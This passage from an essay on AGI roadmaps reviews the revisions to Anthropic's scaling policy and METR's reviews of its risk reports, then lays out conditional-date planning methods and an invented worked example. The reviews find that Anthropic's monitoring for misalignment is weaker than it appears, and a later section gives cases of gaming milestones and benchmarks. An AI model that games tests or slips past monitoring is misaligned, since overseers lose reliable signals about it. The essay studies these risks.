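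### How the policy changed

| Date | Version | Main change affecting AI research |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready before the next capability level |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A threshold for AI research; arguments replace fixed tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Company plans separated from recommendations for the industry |
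| April 2026 | 3.1 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI helps |

An example illustrates the July change. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, whereas a steady pace may simply continue. That is sensible, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold has any effect.

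The change in February 2026 matters more. Anthropic withdrew its original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. It now argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The argument has some force, and a promise is of little use if the company would break it under pressure. But less than nine months after withdrawing the commitment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI research, which is about when a promise to pause might have started to matter.

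### METR's reviews and the decision of November 2026

Anthropic lets outsiders comment on its risk reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk as low.

On 20 October METR published its review of another part of the August report, the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they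 were not sure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the publication process did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such criticism, but the main finding is worrying for a policy built on thresholds, because safety that depends on a model's limited abilities disappears as the model improves.

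METR then examined automated research, with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from this estimate that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

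Anthropic reached a similar conclusion within days. It had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress. Counting expected progress is sensible, since a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would learn of the acceleration a year after it began.

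On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

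Amodei presented these steps as voluntary and thought that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, and researchers quickly find other uses for idle chips, as they did at OpenAI in August. The delay may still be worthwhile if it gives Anthropic time to fix a security problem before it has a more capable model to protect.

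### Dates or thresholds

A target date helps people work together. Heaven describes how OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" and organized its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability around it. Staff can plan backwards from March 2028, and the company can order chips years ahead. A capability threshold helps little with this because nobody knows when AI will reach it, but it stays useful if progress is faster or slower than expected.

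Companies have an incentive to conclude that they have met their target dates and that they are still below their capability thresholds. Anthropic's announcement in November went against the second incentive, which makes it more believable than a claim to still be below the threshold would have been. But the announcement also had less serious consequences for the company than it could have had, because the policy no longer required a pause.

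Capability thresholds still require forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. If new safeguards take 12 months and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the ability will double three times during the work, so work has to start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to three months once work begins, AI reaches the dangerous level after nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's early policy allowed for this with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which gives about nine months' warning if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer needed to be.

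In practice, each company uses both dates and thresholds. OpenAI restricted Astra because of a capability threshold, and Anthropic sets dates for its safeguards. For example, Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Dates suit safeguards better than AGI because a company can usually describe a safeguard in advance and decide how many people work on it.

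Anthropic has already met one of these goals. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself here too, though against a comparison it had chosen in advance. It had also planned better red-teaming of this kind as one of its measures for the automated research threshold, and the method was ready five weeks before Anthropic announced that it had reached that threshold. If AI had in fact reached the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the safeguard came nearly three months too late,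 despite meeting its own deadline.

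## How to build a roadmap with conditional dates

A roadmap can include both dates and conditions, though OpenAI's research plan states few conditions and Anthropic's policy gives few dates. Planners in the army, business and the chip industry have developed methods that help, though none developed them for AGI.

### Assumptions, signposts and hedges

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extending current trends was no longer a safe way to plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells planners to list what an existing plan assumes about the future, then look for plausible events that could make each assumption false during the period of the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends on it, and vulnerable if future events could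 overturn it. Planners should concentrate on assumptions that are both.

For each of these assumptions, planners prepare a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption getting weaker or safer. A shaping action is usually meant to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's example is a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case your own breaks down is a hedging action. The planner may also be assuming, without realising it, that the guest can eat seafood. Dewar recommends showing the list of assumptions to people who did not write the plan, who often notice one that is missing.

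Dewar and colleagues also warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and not "the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". An army worries about being misled by its enemies, but a misleading signpost for AGI is more likely to come from a company that wants investors to think it is ahead.

### Spending money to test assumptions

The business professors Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan introduced discovery-driven planning in 1995 for companies entering unfamiliar markets. MacMillan told the magazine Knowledge at Wharton that the only thing he knows about such a plan is "that it's wrong". The aim is to find out quickly and cheaply where it is wrong.

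The planner starts with the profit that would make the project worthwhile and works backwards to the costs and sales it requires. *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* applies this to a toy shop in Sacramento that would need to sell 20,000 items a year. About 60,000 children under nine live in the area, so the shop would need one in three of them as customers, or one in six if each bought two items. The planner can see that this is doubtful before signing a lease. An AGI company could similarly work out how fast its systems must improve to repay its loans, and compare that with the fastest improvement anyone has measured.

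The planner then writes down every assumption, because people forget them, and sets a checkpoint to test each one. McGrath (2008), in *Discovery Driven Planning*, cites research by Russ Ackoff in which the average company took about six weeks to forget half the assumptions behind an important decision. Spending starts small and grows only as tests succeed. McGrath (2022), in *What Everybody Ought To Know About Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of risking $200,000 to find out whether a $20 million opportunity exists. MacMillan adds that a company should plan its withdrawal before it begins, and shouldn't begin if withdrawing would do too much harm to customers, suppliers or staff.

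A roadmap can formalize its conditional dates with gates, like those the ITER Council asked for, and a stop rule that specifies what happens if the project doesn't pass one.

### The chip industry's red targets

Neither method has a standard way to mark a step that nobody knows how to take, but the semiconductor industry's roadmap did. American chipmakers began it in 1992, and groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. Its tables listed what each part of a chip would have to achieve over the next 15 years for the industry to keep progressing at the same rate as before.

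The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2001) coloured its targets by whether manufacturers knew how to meet them. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that a solution was known, and red that there was no known solution that anyone could manufacture with reasonable confidence. Engineers called the point where the red began the "Red Brick Wall". The editors warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come true regardless of its colour.

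They also admitted that red covered two different situations. The industry might still meet a red target, perhaps late, or never meet it because progress stopped or a workaround made the target irrelevant. Readers couldn't tell from the colour alone which to expect.

The 1999 edition had warned that progress might hit a wall by 2005 at 100 nanometres, a measure of how closely manufacturers could pack the lines on a memory chip. In 2001 the editors thought the industry, which was advancing faster than expected, could reach this wall as early as 2003. But ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) forecast 90-nanometre memory chips for 2004, the same year as in the 2001 table. A red target therefore showed where research was needed but did not reliably predict when progress would stop.

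The roadmap also had unusually clear milestones. A technology counted as in production when two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month. The working groups revised more than 100 tables in 2002 and all of them in 2003, so the colours in them were never more than a couple of years out of date. Engineers had an advantage over AGI planners because they could state the exact size a part had to be in 2016, even if nobody knew how to make it.

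### Evidence that these methods help

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing could prove a planning method's value in the short term, and that even following a plan for years wouldn't prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful. Dewar's best business example is a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed the economic boom would continue. His team pointed out this assumption, but the downturn came before the company had fully worked out what to do.

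Testing ideas and abandoning the weak ones, which is one part of discovery-driven planning, has better evidence behind it. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms. Entrepreneurs trained to treat their plans as hypotheses abandoned more ideas than the others. They also tended to change strategy a few times, rather than never or constantly. The financial results are less clear. In an earlier trial, after about a year and a half, the trained firms were no more likely to have started earning revenue, but their average revenue was higher, according to Innovation Growth Lab. A start-up can also test an idea far more cheaply than an AI company can test whether a larger model will learn on the job.

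Stop rules work less well in practice than they seem to. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives were strongly biased towards continuing with failing products. Neither better information nor letting the executives set their own stop rule at launch reduced the bias much. It shrank most when they committed to a predetermined rule or when a new person made the decision, but it never disappeared.

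*Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the phone maker Sony Ericsson, found that projects grew despite gates meant to limit early commitment. Nobody knew enough at the early gates to show that a project was a bad idea, and by the time they knew more, they were concentrating on finishing it. When a team lowered its forecasts, managers paid the project more attention, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. AGI projects could easily repeat this pattern, since the early uncertainty is greater and a half-built data center is hard to abandon.

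### A short AGI roadmap

The following roadmap is an illustration. All its probabilities, dates and pass marks are invented.

The planners first define the goal by a test. An outside body chooses 200 month-long projects at random from 100 occupations that involve little physical work. One AI system and a group of experienced professionals do the same projects, and the AI must cost no more than the professionals. Judges compare the results without knowing which are the AI's, and the system passes if its work is at least as good on 160 of the 200 projects. The planners state at the start that the test excludes physical work.

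They then list the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

| Assumption | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough | Whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar job as they work | Fund a separate team to try other methods |
| Effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year | Chip deliveries, and the cost of reaching a fixed result | Keep a slower plan that uses only chips already ordered |
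| No pause in development lasts more than a year | New laws, and serious failures in monitoring AI | Prepare safety research that could use the idle chips |

Next they mark the steps by colour. Building data centers is white. Making AI more reliable on long software projects is yellow, because companies know ways to do it. Learning a new job from experience is red, and so is doing good work where nobody can quickly check the answer. Unlike the chip industry, the planners also divide the red steps by how likely they think it is that today's methods will eventually be enough. Here they estimate 50%.

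This gives a fast path, where today's methods are enough, and a slow path, where somebody has to discover something new. The planners can now give a range of dates for each.

| Goal reached by the end of | Fast path | Slow path | Overall, if the paths are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| 2031 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 2036 | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| 2046 | 96% | 64% | 80% |

The median date is around 2030 on the fast path and around 2041 on the slow path. The overall median is about 2033. All these figures depend on the other two assumptions holding, so even the last column is conditional.

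The planners could work forwards from today's systems or, as the fusion planners of 1976 did, backwards from the finished product. Either way, they need milestones that help tell the two paths apart. Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan (2008), in *Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work*, recommend ranking the main uncertainties and building the milestones around them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) advises forecasters to choose clear, distinct intermediate questions whose answers aren't almost certain in advance.

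One possible milestone is a job trial. By the end of 2028, an AI system must work for three months in each of 50 firms it has never encountered and, by the third month, make no more mistakes than new employees who started on the same day. Another is opening a data center five times as powerful as today's largest.

An outside body with no financial interest in the result should run the trial. It should choose the firms, keep the tasks secret until the start, and publish the outcome without needing the company's permission. The company must also register every attempt in advance, because a system with a 20% chance of passing by luck has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

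Finally, the roadmap states what the company will do after each result. If the system passes, the company introduces its safeguards earlier and funds the next stage. If it fails, the company stops increasing its spending on new data centers and puts more money into other methods. Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, with little change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't fully foresee.

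The experiments with executives suggest the opposite danger, that people who are free to decide later will continue the project. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic, give the decision to someone who did not start the project, treat the planned response as the default, and require anyone who overrides it to publish their reasons.

### How a result moves the forecast

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of passing the job trial on time if the world is on the fast path, and a 20% chance if it is on the slow one. The paths start out equally likely. If the system passes, the probability of the fast path becomes

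(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The chance of reaching the goal by the end of 2031 is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

If the system fails, the probability of the fast path falls to 0.2, and the chance of reaching the goal falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Opening the data center is a much weaker milestone, because a company with enough money might do it on either path.

| Milestone | Chance on the fast path | Chance on the slow path | Forecast for 2031 if hit | Forecast for 2031 if missed |
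|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job trial | 80% | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Data center | 60% | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure how much an intermediate question helps by how far its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the final one. Their measure of uncertainty for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If q is the chance of hitting the milestone, its value of information is

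H(forecast now) − q × H(forecast if hit) − (1 − q) × H(forecast if missed).

This comes to about 0.100 for the job trial and 0.003 for the data center, so the job trial is more than 30 times as informative.

Good milestones are hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose intermediate questions for 293 prediction-market questions, and measured how far market prices moved when the answers came in. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. People may do better with a structured method. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts built branching diagrams of questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is weak evidence,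 because only eight superforecasters judged the questions and the measure depends on their estimates of how they would update.

The calculation for the job trial assumes that, once the path is known, the trial result doesn't change the chance of reaching the goal. That may be false, because a system that learns quickly on the job might also speed up the remaining research. Suppose that on the fast path the chance of reaching the goal is 75% after a pass and 50% after a failure, which still averages 70%. The forecast would then rise to 62% after a pass and fall to 18% after a failure. The planners should state this assumption, because readers can't interpret the result without it.

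They should also decide beforehand how to treat a late pass. Suppose the chance of passing up to a year late is 15% on the fast path and 30% on the slow one. A pass in 2029 would then leave the forecast at 30%, compared with 15% if the system still hadn't passed by the end of that year.

### When a team aims at the milestone

The 58% also assumes that the company doesn't prepare specially for the job trial. Once staff bonuses or the next round of funding depend on the result, the company might train its system on thousands of simulated first months on the job. Suppose this raises the chance of passing to 90% on the fast path and 60% on the slow one. A pass now raises the forecast only to 46%, while a failure still lowers it to 22%. Readers who didn't know about the special training would raise their forecast to 58% after a pass, which is too high.

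This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Sarma and colleagues describe several cases in AI. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public ranking but released a different version. In another case, GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from a well-known AI benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.

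Gates have the same weakness. Teams that know what figures will win funding can revise their assumptions until they get those figures, as the business professor Clay Christensen pointed out (quoted in *Professor Clay Christensen endorses DDP in January 2008 HBR*, Rita McGrath Group, 2008).

Aiming at a milestone can lead to real progress if the company improves its system's ability to learn any job. Using new tasks and firms for each attempt makes the milestone harder to pass without that ability.

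### Scoring the conditions

A sceptic could object that a roadmap with enough conditions can never be wrong. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2031, the planners can blame a shortage of chips, a new law or a pause. This is a fair objection to the 1976 fusion plan, which gave no probability that the money would come.

Planners should also publish the probability that the conditions will hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that compute keeps growing and no long pause occurs, and that the goal has a 40% chance of being reached by 2031 if both conditions hold and a 15% chance otherwise. The unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35, and the planners should print this 35% beside the 40%. Publishing these probabilities also discourages planners from adding conditions as excuses, since each extra condition makes it less likely that all of them will hold.

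Anyone can then score the forecasts of whether each condition will hold. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one company gives a 95% chance that no long pause will occur, a rival gives 70%, and a government then imposes a long pause. The first company scores 0.95² ≈ 0.90 and the rival scores 0.49. Nobody can score what either company forecast for a world without a pause, but the first company still gets a worse score for its overconfidence. For this to work, the roadmap must define a "long pause" and name who decides whether one has happened.

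A roadmap should include perhaps 20 dated milestones and conditions, each with a probability, because a single score is weak evidence of skill. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 on every one, so planners who can't beat that average have shown no skill. A rival roadmap with its own probabilities would be a harder comparison. It would also provide the competing plan that Dewar and colleagues thought was necessary for a proper test.

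Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks for forecasts about human extinction from AI by 2100, about four earlier indicators, and about how each indicator would change the extinction forecast. The forecasts about the indicators can be scored decades before the one about extinction, and critics can see whether they disagree about how likely an indicator is or about what it would mean for the risk of extinction.

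Readers can also check whether a roadmap's forecasts are consistent on the day it appears. Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts after the milestone is hit and after it is missed, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The job trial has a 50% chance of success, so 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 22% = 40%. If a company promised to move to 58% after a pass but stay at 40% after a failure, its forecast today should be 49%. If the system fails the trial in 2028 and the company still gives 40% for 2031, the company has to explain what else it has learned.
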